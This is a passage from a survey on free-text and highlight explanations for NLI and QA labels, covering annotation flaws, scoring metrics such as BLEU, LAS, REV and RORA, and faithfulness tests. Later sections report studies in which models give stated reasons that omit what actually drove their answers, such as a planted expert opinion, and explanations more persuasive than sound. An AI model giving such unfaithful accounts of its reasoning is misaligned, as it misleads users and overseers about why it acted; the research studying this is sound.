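On average, 57.66% of the explanations were invalid arguments, which Valentino and colleagues call surprising. Validity is a demanding standard, though, since even good explanations leave out steps. If we count only logical errors and explanations with no discernible argument, the failure rate drops to about 20% for e-SNLI, 22% for WorldTree and 53% for QASC.

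One of the logical errors comes from a QASC question about which group of animals chordates belong to, with the answer "vertebrates". The explanation given is that chordates have a closed circulatory system and so do vertebrates. But two groups can share a trait without one belonging to the other, as cats and dogs do in having four legs.

An explanation can also be valid without being good. For a premise about four people bandaging a head wound and a hypothesis about people bandaging an injured head, one annotator wrote, "People are bandaging an injured head wound." The argument is valid because it almost repeats its conclusion. Nearly a third of the e-SNLI explanations were valid but had redundant premises, often because of this kind of repetition.

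Valentino and colleagues also checked whether the explanations in the two multiple-choice datasets were contrastive. They counted an explanation as non-contrastive if the question had more than one plausible answer and nothing in the explanation favoured the correct one. By this definition, 26.53% of the WorldTree examples and 49.02% of the QASC examples were non-contrastive. One QASC question asks what plants require for reproduction. The recorded answer is "animals", because animals probably disperse seeds, but the options also include "sunlight" and "nutrients". Valentino and colleagues blame QASC's automatically generated wrong options, some of which are also reasonable answers. Asking for a contrast would not help in such cases, as with the glue-stick question in ECQA.

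### Justifying someone else's label

A why-question can also fail because the annotator disagrees with the label it presupposes. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation from an annotator who is unsure about the label is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". The dataset doesn't show which explanations these are, since every explanation appears next to the gold label as if its author agreed with that label.

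In LiveNLI, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues, 48 people chose labels themselves and wrote 1,415 explanations for their choices. Most of the dataset's 122 pairs were selected because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, but all five earlier annotators had agreed on 12. Even for some of these 12, LiveNLI's annotators chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons. Those reasons would be missing if they had only explained the gold label.

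Annotators also sometimes judged different parts of the hypothesis, as their explanations show. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, and others whether the stance was the reason for it. Two people could therefore both choose "neutral" while answering different questions. Jiang and colleagues found this kind of difference in 28 of the 122 pairs.

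People who choose their own labels can still make mistakes. In LiveNLI, six explanations show that the annotator had misread the sentences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) set out to separate such errors from differences of interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label they considered possible. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no one who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

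Annotators rejected or doubted about 11% of their own explanations. Of the 878 pair-label combinations, 129 turned out to be errors. Genuine disagreement remained after this check, with an average of 1.5 acceptable labels per pair.

In one pair, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. Outside judges can therefore accept an explanation that its own author has rejected, which is a reason not to rely only on them.

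*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) says that VariErr's explanations capture reasoning at the time of labelling rather than a later rationalisation, but people can rationalise a choice within seconds.

### Same label, different reasons

e-SNLI has three explanations for each pair in its validation and test sets, which makes it possible to compare the reasons people give for the same label. *LITEX* (2025) does so by sorting them into six kinds of reasoning based on the text, such as a link between word meanings, and two based on knowledge of the world. Two annotators who applied the categories independently agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.862.

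Of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, 61.2% had explanations of more than one kind. The proportion was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. The rules may explain some of this difference, because an annotator who has to account for every part of a hypothesis may need several kinds of reason. The researchers also split some long explanations into separate inferences, so not all of the variety comes from differences between annotators.

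Much of this variety is not visible in the highlights. For one contradiction, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, while the other explained that people don't wear a tank top in Alaska. Elsewhere, annotators highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

Hong and colleagues applied these categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, where people can also differ on the label. In one pair, an author starts with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Four LiveNLI annotators gave these answers, paraphrased here:

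| Annotator | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Neutral | Nothing in the text says whether the hunches were realistic. |
| w8 | Contradiction | The text doesn't say that the hunches were unrealistic. |
| w4 | Contradiction | Someone planning to write on a topic probably knows enough about it. |
| w7 | Contradiction | The author gave evidence for the hunches. |

The first two annotators gave the same kind of reason for different labels. The last three chose the same label, but w8's reason counts only against "entailment", while the other two reasons also count against "neutral". In a dataset with one gold label, w8's explanation would look like a bad explanation of "contradiction", although it is a good explanation of "neutral".

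When two annotators choose the same label, that is weak evidence that they had the same reason. In both datasets, giving the same kind of reason was better evidence that they had chosen the same label. This is partly because of how the categories are defined, since pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something leads naturally to "neutral". The kind of reason also depends on the annotator's habits. Annotator w4 relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 20% for w1 and 16% for w8. Nobody can check for such habits in e-SNLI, because it doesn't record who wrote each explanation.

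### Would people rather read a model's explanation?

Crowd-written explanations have many faults, so language models might write better ones. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, tested this with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They gave it the correct label and some sample explanations, which came either from the dataset or from the researchers, then asked crowd workers to compare its explanation with the one in the dataset. The table shows how often people preferred each explanation, excluding ties.

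| Dataset | Dataset samples: GPT-3 / crowd | Researchers' samples: GPT-3 / crowd |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% |

The more carefully collected datasets did much better than CoS-E, and GPT-3 did better when given better samples. When the samples came from CoS-E, it even copied their line about rivers and valleys.

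Whether an explanation added new information was almost unrelated to whether people found it acceptable (a correlation of 0.05). Grammar was more closely related to acceptability (0.31). GPT-3's explanations contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI. Raters often thought that ECQA explanations contained too much information, possibly, as Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest, because nobody had asked them to consider why the other options were wrong. Raters who see only the plain question may find that part of an explanation unnecessary.

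A later version of GPT-3 had trouble with the foil, which e-SNLI leaves unspecified. Jiang and colleagues found that 67.8% of its explanations for "contradiction" supported that label, compared with 88.2% for the other two labels. The explanations that failed often argued only that the hypothesis might not be true, the same mistake annotator w8 made. These figures come from a small sample judged by one researcher.

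More recent comparisons are closer. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), 70.8% of model-written explanations reached more than moderate agreement with human-written ones, although this measures similarity rather than which explanations people prefer. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), a study of online rumours, six people rated explanations for ten claims on a five-point scale. They found ChatGPT's explanations more persuasive than human experts' (4.12 against 3.67) and more informative (4.13 against 3.81), but less concise. The two were almost equal in soundness, at 3.67 and 3.63. These differences are uncertain because there were only ten claims, but explanations that are more persuasive without being sounder call for caution.

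Models also explain too many labels. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) asked four open models to explain each possible label for the VariErr pairs, and allowed them to decline if a label made no sense. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, and the fourth nearly did, while the human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. The models also wrote at least twice as many explanations as people did, and longer ones.

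The models then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1, and the scores depended on whether they were given the explanations separately or together. Llama-70B's scores averaged 0.85 when it scored explanations one at a time, but 0.65 when it was given all its explanations for the pair together. Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 crowd workers, as long as the cut-off wasn't too strict.

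However, seeing both sides doesn't always help people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and models rated how plausible an answer was, with or without model-written arguments. After reading arguments for and against an answer, people rated correct answers as less plausible and wrong answers as more plausible than before.

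## How can an answer to "why this label?" be scored?

The easiest way to score a model's explanation is to compare its wording with one a person wrote for the same label. The usual measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts matching words and short phrases and gives a score from 0 to 100.

Shared wording is a poor measure of an explanation's quality when a label has several good explanations. A model could explain the race-dog contradiction by writing "No dog can be in two places at once", which would score close to zero because it shares almost no words with the reference explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". The sentence "A race track is usually in someone's yard" would score highly because it lacks only the word "not", yet it is false and supports the wrong label.

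Camburu and colleagues had three explanations for each test pair in e-SNLI, so they could score one annotator against the other two. The table compares that result with the results of three of their models. The annotators' share of correct explanations comes from the researchers' separate check of 1,000 examples.

| Who wrote the explanation | BLEU | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model that chooses a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
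| Model that explains before choosing a label | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| The same, with attention to individual words | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| Annotator | 22.51 | about 90% |

BLEU ranked the three models correctly but gave the annotators about the same score as the worst one. This is probably because models write typical sentences, while people's sentences vary more. Camburu and colleagues concluded that the measure was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand instead.

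Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations per example, because a single reference penalises other valid answers. Extra references don't solve a problem that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raise in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. If the gold label is "contradiction" and a model outputs "neutral", the human references support "contradiction". The model then scores higher for an explanation that supports "contradiction" than for one that explains its own output.

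Newer measures compare meaning instead of wording, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an explanation is more useful to a classifier. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of GPT-2 on the ECQA questions, one that only wrote explanations and one that also learned to classify. The first version's explanations were closer in meaning to the human ones (0.31 against 0.25), and raters found valid reasoning in more of them (28.5% against 10.7%). Yet a classifier trained on each set of explanations did about equally well, choosing the right answer 46.0% and 46.8% of the time. An explanation's resemblance to human writing, its validity and its usefulness to a classifier therefore need to be measured separately.

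### When a fuller highlight scores worse

Researchers usually score highlights with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's highlighted words that the annotator also highlighted) and recall (the share of the annotator's highlighted words that the model also highlighted). Suppose the annotator highlights only "extraordinarily horrendous" in the film review whose writer uses those words for the film and refuses to waste more on it.

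Suppose the reference explanation highlights two words, one of which is "horrendous". A model that highlights both words along with "not going to waste any more words" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/9, so its F1 is 0.36. A model that highlights only "horrendous" misses half the evidence but gets a higher F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2.

Researchers often train models to highlight all the evidence, which makes faithfulness easier to test. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise scoring such models only against human highlights that also mark all the evidence.

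A model's highlight can match the annotator's exactly, earning a perfect F1, and still score near zero on comprehensiveness, which Carton and colleagues measured as the drop in the probability of the model's label after removing the highlighted words. In one of their examples, a comment contained two insults and the annotator highlighted only one. Removing that insult lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other remained.

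### Helping an observer predict the label

Simulatability scores an explanation without comparing it to a human-written one. An observer tries to predict a model's label from the input alone, then from the input and the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy. Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the observer so that they could score whole datasets.

An explanation can raise this score simply by stating the label. To control for that, Hase and colleagues also had the observer predict the label from the explanation alone. If it succeeded, they counted the explanation as leaking. Their leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

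LAS = ½ (mean gain on leaking items + mean gain on non-leaking items)

Here is an invented example with 100 items.

| | Items | Accuracy from input | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.19, while the adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. The raw gain does not show that explanations made prediction slightly worse when they didn't give away the label.

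Each non-leaking item in this example counts as much as four leaking ones. On real data the imbalance can be much greater. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. Half of the e-SNLI score therefore depends on about 3% of the items. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

Human explanations had a LAS of 4.3 percentage points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. The best model, which wrote an explanation for each possible label before choosing a label, scored 6.7 and 10.3. Another model scored −15.8 on e-SNLI, although its BLEU score was nearly the same as the best model's (19.5 against 20.9).

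Three of the researchers checked whether T5 was a suitable observer by taking its place for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but their gains on individual items agreed less (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations were most closely related to whether the explanation gave away the label, and were not related to LAS.

### Is leakage a fault or an answer?

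Hase and colleagues say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and LAS doesn't penalize it. A leaking explanation gets full credit for its gain within its own group. But in a further experiment, they trained models with a penalty for leaking. One model's leakage on the CoS-E questions fell from about 86% to 75%, without a significant change in its LAS.

This penalty conflicts with answering the why-question, because an explanation that rules out the other labels tends to reveal the correct one, as in the example of the woman in the park.

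An explanation can give away a label in three ways. It can state the label, as in "The answer is contradiction," use a phrase that happens to go with one label in the dataset, or give a reason that establishes the label. A test that measures only whether the label can be guessed from the explanation, like the classifier that recovered 96.83% of the e-SNLI labels, treats all three alike, even though only the first two deserve a penalty.

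### Measuring what an explanation adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, address the first kind of leakage by comparing each explanation with an empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which merely combines the question and the answer. Chen and colleagues train one model to predict the label from this restatement and another to predict it from the restatement and the real explanation. With b for the restatement, r for the explanation and y for the label, the score is

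REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

The score is positive if the explanation adds information in favour of the label, zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it makes the label less likely. Human explanations averaged 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI.

Chen and colleagues blame the e-SNLI result on explanations that follow templates such as "A implies B". The comparison may also be responsible, because the restatement for an NLI pair contains a word such as "implies" or "contradicts", or a paraphrase of one, and can therefore reveal the label by itself. If the restatement gives the correct label a probability of 0.93, even a perfect explanation can score no more than −log 0.93, or about 0.07.

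On 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked explanations from four sources in the same order as human raters did. LAS reversed the order of two sources and gave high scores to empty restatements.

REV does not test whether an explanation or its label is true. Chen and colleagues applied it to the step-by-step reasoning of two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their reasoning received similar REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Reasoning that led to wrong answers scored nearly as well as reasoning that led to right ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

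Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to remove the leak instead of comparing against it. Their method has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most, averaged over the dataset, count as leaks. A small model is more likely to pick up shortcuts than reasoning.
2. An editor trained in the same way as the one in MiCE rewrites those words to suit each possible label. The question and the correct label stay the same.
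3. A larger model learns to predict the correct label from all these versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

The RORA score is the gain in log-probability that the explanation gives this larger model, compared with a model that sees only the question.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists facts, including that people can ride horses. A good score should rank the facts first, with or without an added statement of the answer. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

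| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

RORA is the only one of the three that passes. It could still remove good reasons along with leaks, since a word such as "cannot" may both reveal a label and express the reason for it. This did not seem to hurt the ECQA explanations, which reject the wrong options one by one. They scored 1.30, compared with 0.40 for CoS-E and 0.33 for restatements. The risk is probably greater for e-SNLI, where each label has its own templates, but Jiang, Lu and colleagues did not test it.

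RORA also agreed better with people's ratings of individual explanations, with a correlation of 0.36, against 0.05 for REV. However, the raters had instructions to reward information that went beyond the question and answer, which is what RORA measures, and to ignore whether it was true. One model-written explanation is meant to support the claim that the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers, in Los Angeles, to the White Sox, in Chicago. It gives the wall's length as 1,948 km. This is far too low, and since the cities are about 2,800 km apart, it would support the opposite answer.

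### Scores that need no reference

Researchers can also train a model to grade explanations directly. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) compared four such graders with human raters. They had trained T5 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to write labels and explanations, and tested both models on 19 datasets covering NLI, fact-checking and errors in summaries. For the comparison, 468 people rated 1,560 explanations from three datasets, one of each type.

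Each rater judged whether the explanation justified the given label, on a scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (1). The table shows how closely each automatic score followed the average rating.

| Score | How it works | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Estimates whether people would accept the explanation | 0.484 |
| Themis | Rates relevance from 1 to 5 | 0.387 |
| Auto-J | Rates the response from 1 to 10 | 0.123 |
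| TigerScore | Scores errors, so lower is better | −0.219 |

The Acceptability score comes from a model that Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues trained on people's judgements of GPT-3's explanations for NLI pairs. It did about equally well on all three datasets, although only one was for NLI, but a correlation of 0.48 is too weak to trust the score for a single explanation. Comparing models by their scores can also be misleading. One version of T5 got a higher human rating than another (0.653 against 0.621) but a lower Acceptability score (0.309 against 0.369).

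The human study included only explanations for labels the model had predicted correctly, so it doesn't show whether the scores would catch a convincing defence of a wrong label. The raters also saw only the gold label, not the alternatives, so an explanation that supported two labels equally well could have received full marks.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

In the tests so far, the observer predicts the same label that the explanation is about. A model could pass by arguing persuasively for whatever label it had output, even if its real reasons were different. A harder test is to change the question and have the observer predict the model's new answer.

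In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth gave 28 people this task. The participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The effect depended on how the researchers had altered the question.

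| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption changed | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

With so few participants, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Some of the added confidence may also come from considering the questions twice, since no group did so without explanations. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge explanations by how confident they make people feel.

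The participants' comments suggest that explanations were most useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. When the alteration changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, the explanation gave participants no basis for a prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

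Language models gained far more as observers than people did. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains may be inflated, because the models could apparently decline to guess, and lost credit when they did. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes/no questions, which is worse than guessing. The models' predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human participants.

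*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also used a model as the observer and reached a more favourable result. Explanations helped predict behaviour on related inputs for every model in the study. Models also benefited from privileged self-knowledge, which suggests their explanations contain information an outside observer couldn't supply. The two studies are compatible because an explanation can contain predictive information that people fail to use.

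### Scoring each alternative separately

None of these scores shows which alternatives an explanation rules out. A foil-aware score would test whether the explanation favours the label over each named alternative. With x for the input, r for the explanation, y for the label and f for the foil, one version is

gain over f = log [p(y | x, r) / p(f | x, r)] − log [p(y | x) / p(f | x)]

The probabilities could be a model's or the shares of readers who choose each label. The figures below are invented.

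| Explanation of the race-dog label | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Gain over neutral | Gain over entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |
| A race track is not usually in someone's yard. | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.79 |
| A dog cannot run on a race track and around his yard at the same time. | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Both explanations raise the probability of "contradiction", so an ordinary score would credit both. The separate gains show that the first explanation does nothing to favour "contradiction" over "neutral". If the question names no foil and the explanation is supposed to rule out every other label, the lowest gain is the relevant one.

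Several existing methods include parts of this test. The measure δ in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* compares a label with one foil at a time, and the paper leaves combinations of foils to future work. δ also scores features of the input instead of written explanations. Paranjape and colleagues swapped or hid the two answers in an explanation to test whether a model relied on the contrast. Their test has only one foil. It also examines the model's use of the explanation, so it doesn't directly measure how strongly the explanation favours the right answer.

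Kunz and colleagues came closer by splitting each ECQA question into five decisions. Their classifier saw one option at a time with an explanation and judged whether the explanation justified or refuted that option. With human explanations, it picked the right answer 94.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% without any. But each option came with its own explanation, so the result doesn't show whether a single explanation of the correct answer rules out the other four. Valentino and colleagues did check this when they counted the non-contrastive explanations in WorldTree and QASC, but they did it by hand and judged each explanation as a whole, not separately for each option.

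A foil-aware score would still need a control for leakage, like those in REV or RORA, because an explanation that only states the label, such as "The answer is contradiction", would score well against every foil. Someone also has to choose the foils, which Jacovi and Goldberg call non-trivial. Testing every foil is easy with three NLI labels, but a model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of possible outputs. And if a foil is also a correct answer, as "school" was for the question about glue sticks, an accurate explanation should not score well against it.

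Human ratings are simple to adapt. Besides asking whether an explanation justifies "contradiction", researchers could ask whether it gives a reason to reject "neutral" and, separately, "entailment".

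## Does the reason a model states for a label affect its choice?

Even a score that tests an explanation against every foil measures only how well the explanation supports the label. The stated reason may have played no part in the model's choice, so a good explanation of why the label is correct can be a false explanation of why the model chose it.

This can happen because choosing a label and explaining it are different tasks. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large model trained on both could learn to do both well without using the same information for each. Prompting a model for an explanation without such training has a similar problem. According to Eftekharizadeh (2026) in *What Would Falsify It?*, an explanation that follows an answer comes from a separate computation. That computation takes the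 answer as part of its input, but nothing guarantees that it uses whatever produced the answer.

Eftekharizadeh gave four small open models multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was, for example, (B). The expert's answer was always wrong. The three main models chose that answer on about 22% of questions without the sentence, and the sentence raised this by 64 to 68 percentage points. The true answer to "Why did you choose (B)?" was therefore usually the expert's opinion, but at most 1.8% of explanations gave that reason in three of the four models, and 6.4% did in the fourth.

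An explanation that omits a cause could still depend on it, so Eftekharizadeh also looked inside the models for signs that the expert's answer influenced the explanation. In the most promising case, altering a pattern of internal activity that encoded the expert's answer had an effect. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled data produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so the question remains open.

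### Two earlier tests

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether labels and explanations respond similarly to changes in the input. They used T5 language models trained to output both for e-SNLI and CoS-E. When they added random noise to the numbers representing the input words, labels and explanations stayed stable up to similar noise levels and then degraded together. Hiding the words that mattered most for the label also damaged the explanation more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise damaged the label more.

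They describe this as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For the race-dog pair, the label and the explanation might both depend on the word "yard", the label because "yard" often occurs in contradictions and the explanation because race tracks are not usually in yards. Hiding the word would then affect both, even though the stated reason had not produced the label.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues changed a model's label by inserting words into its input, then checked whether its new explanation mentioned those words. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model chose "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model switched to "contradiction",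 but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

This test fits Lipton's account of contrast because it compares two actual cases that differ in one respect. The word "blue" explains why the second pair received "contradiction" while the first received "neutral". The model's explanation cites the man's height, which is the same in both pairs.

Atanasova and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets. For the type that did worst on each dataset, they found an unmentioned insertion of this kind for 37% of e-SNLI examples and 59% of CoS-E examples. These figures depend on how many label-changing insertions the search finds, so they are not overall rates of unfaithfulness.

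In a second test, the researchers turned a model's stated reason into a new input. The model had explained a "neutral" label by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it chose "entailment". Its explanation had followed a standard e-SNLI template for neutral pairs, but the model didn't apply that reason when it labeled the two sentences directly.

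A model could pass the insertion test by mentioning every word of the input. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore also count insertions that make no difference. Their score is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. They used reinforcement learning to reward two 8-billion-parameter models when an explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or omitted one that didn't. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66 on datasets that included e-SNLI, and reached 0.69 on StrategyQA, which was not used in training.

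Ordinary supervised training had a more limited effect. The models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers, but their explanations still tended not to mention those insertions. A model can apparently have the information needed for a faithful explanation and still leave it out.

### Supplying the missing fact

A contrastive explanation sometimes identifies a change to the input that would test it. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that the option's description lacks a certain fact, a researcher can add the fact and see whether the model's choice changes. Rastogi (2026) ran this test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions about people and films. Each question had four or six options, with a short profile of each.

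In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving the director's death as 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence was false for that film, but it didn't need to be true because the stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information.

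A switch like this could have other causes, so the experiment has two controls. To check whether any added text would have the same effect, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected option's profile. To check whether the location mattered, Rastogi added each of the two sentences to an option that the model had not mentioned and also lacked the fact. In the film example, only adding the missing fact to the rejected film's profile changed the choice.

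The models always output their most probable next word, and they made the same choice every time a question was repeated unchanged. Each new question was asked in a fresh prompt that did not include the model's earlier complaint.

The main experiment had three parts. The first used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with four options, the second used three other models with four options, and the third used the original three models with six options. The table compares two edits at a time. "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the first edit moved the choice to the edited option, and in 7 cases only the second did. The p-values, in brackets, are corrected for 12 comparisons.

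| Edits compared | First three models, four options | Other three models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected option | 25 to 7 (0.021) | 10 to 6 (1.00) | 32 to 15 (0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (0.24) | 13 to 4 (0.25) | 22 to 5 (0.017) |
| Missing fact at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 34 to 18 (0.24) | 15 to 18 (1.00) | 51 to 25 (0.035) |
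| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (0.35) | 11 to 9 (1.00) | 36 to 9 (0.0008) |

The best evidence that the stated reason mattered is the 25 to 7 result, an odds ratio of 3.57. It remained significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect is small. Out of about 380 cases, the missing fact moved the choice in only 18 more than the irrelevant sentence did. The effects in the other two parts of the experiment were in the same direction but not significant.

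Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option. If a model rejects options because they lack a date of death, adding a date to any option without one should make the model more likely to choose that option. In the first part of the experiment, this effect was not significant after correction (p = 0.24). It was significant with six options, but not when Rastogi left out Mistral.

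The strongest result came from adding the same irrelevant sentence to different options. With six options, the sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to the unmentioned one (36 to 9), so the difference didn't come from what the sentence said. The option a model names as rejected is often its second choice. Before any edit, the rejected options had an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the unmentioned ones, so a smaller increase in probability might have been enough to change the choice. Rastogi could test this explanation properly in only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

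This effect of location cannot explain the 25 to 7 result, because both sentences were in the same place. But because of it, a missing fact can have more influence at the rejected option than elsewhere even if the stated reason is not the cause.

The missing-fact sentences were also more natural for the models than the other kind. In the third of cases where the two kinds were closest in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An added date can also make an option look like a better answer, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, which was larger on questions where a date couldn't matter in this way.

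A single independent researcher conducted the study, which covers only six small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. All come from or build on the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Rastogi also reports that the program for reading the models' answers at first recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. Without corrections, six comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

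Even a perfect version of this test would leave some doubt about the original choice, since, as Rastogi acknowledges, the model makes a second decision about a changed text. If the choice stays the same, the stated reason may still have affected the original decision, because the rejected option could have other faults serious enough to rule it out.

### Asking for the edit that would change the answer

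A researcher can also test a contrastive explanation by asking the model which change to the input would have produced the foil. If the model predicted a high risk of heart disease, its answer might be that it would have predicted a low risk had the patient's blood pressure been 110. The researcher can then enter the changed details in a new conversation and see whether the prediction changes.

MiCE also edits a text until the label changes, but it tries each edit on the classifier before choosing one. A model that explains its own label with such an edit has to correctly predict how it would respond to the edited text. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) prompted a model to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that most of the seven models it tested could produce edits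 that changed their answers, but that the models did especially badly on mathematics problems. In one example, a model had to revise a problem so that the answer became 25, but the correct answer to its revised problem was 22.

Changing the answer is easy if the edit can be large. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured how much larger each edit was than necessary. They used predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, with only two to four features per case. This let them collect a model's prediction for every possible case and find the smallest change that would alter it. If z is the original case, z′ the model's edited version and z* the nearest case with the other label, the excess distance is

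d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where d measures how far apart two cases are, from 0 to 1.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit that would change the prediction, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To raise a house's predicted value above $1.5 million, o3 gave it the maximum area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. Such an edit changes the prediction but reveals almost nothing about why the original house was predicted to be worth less.

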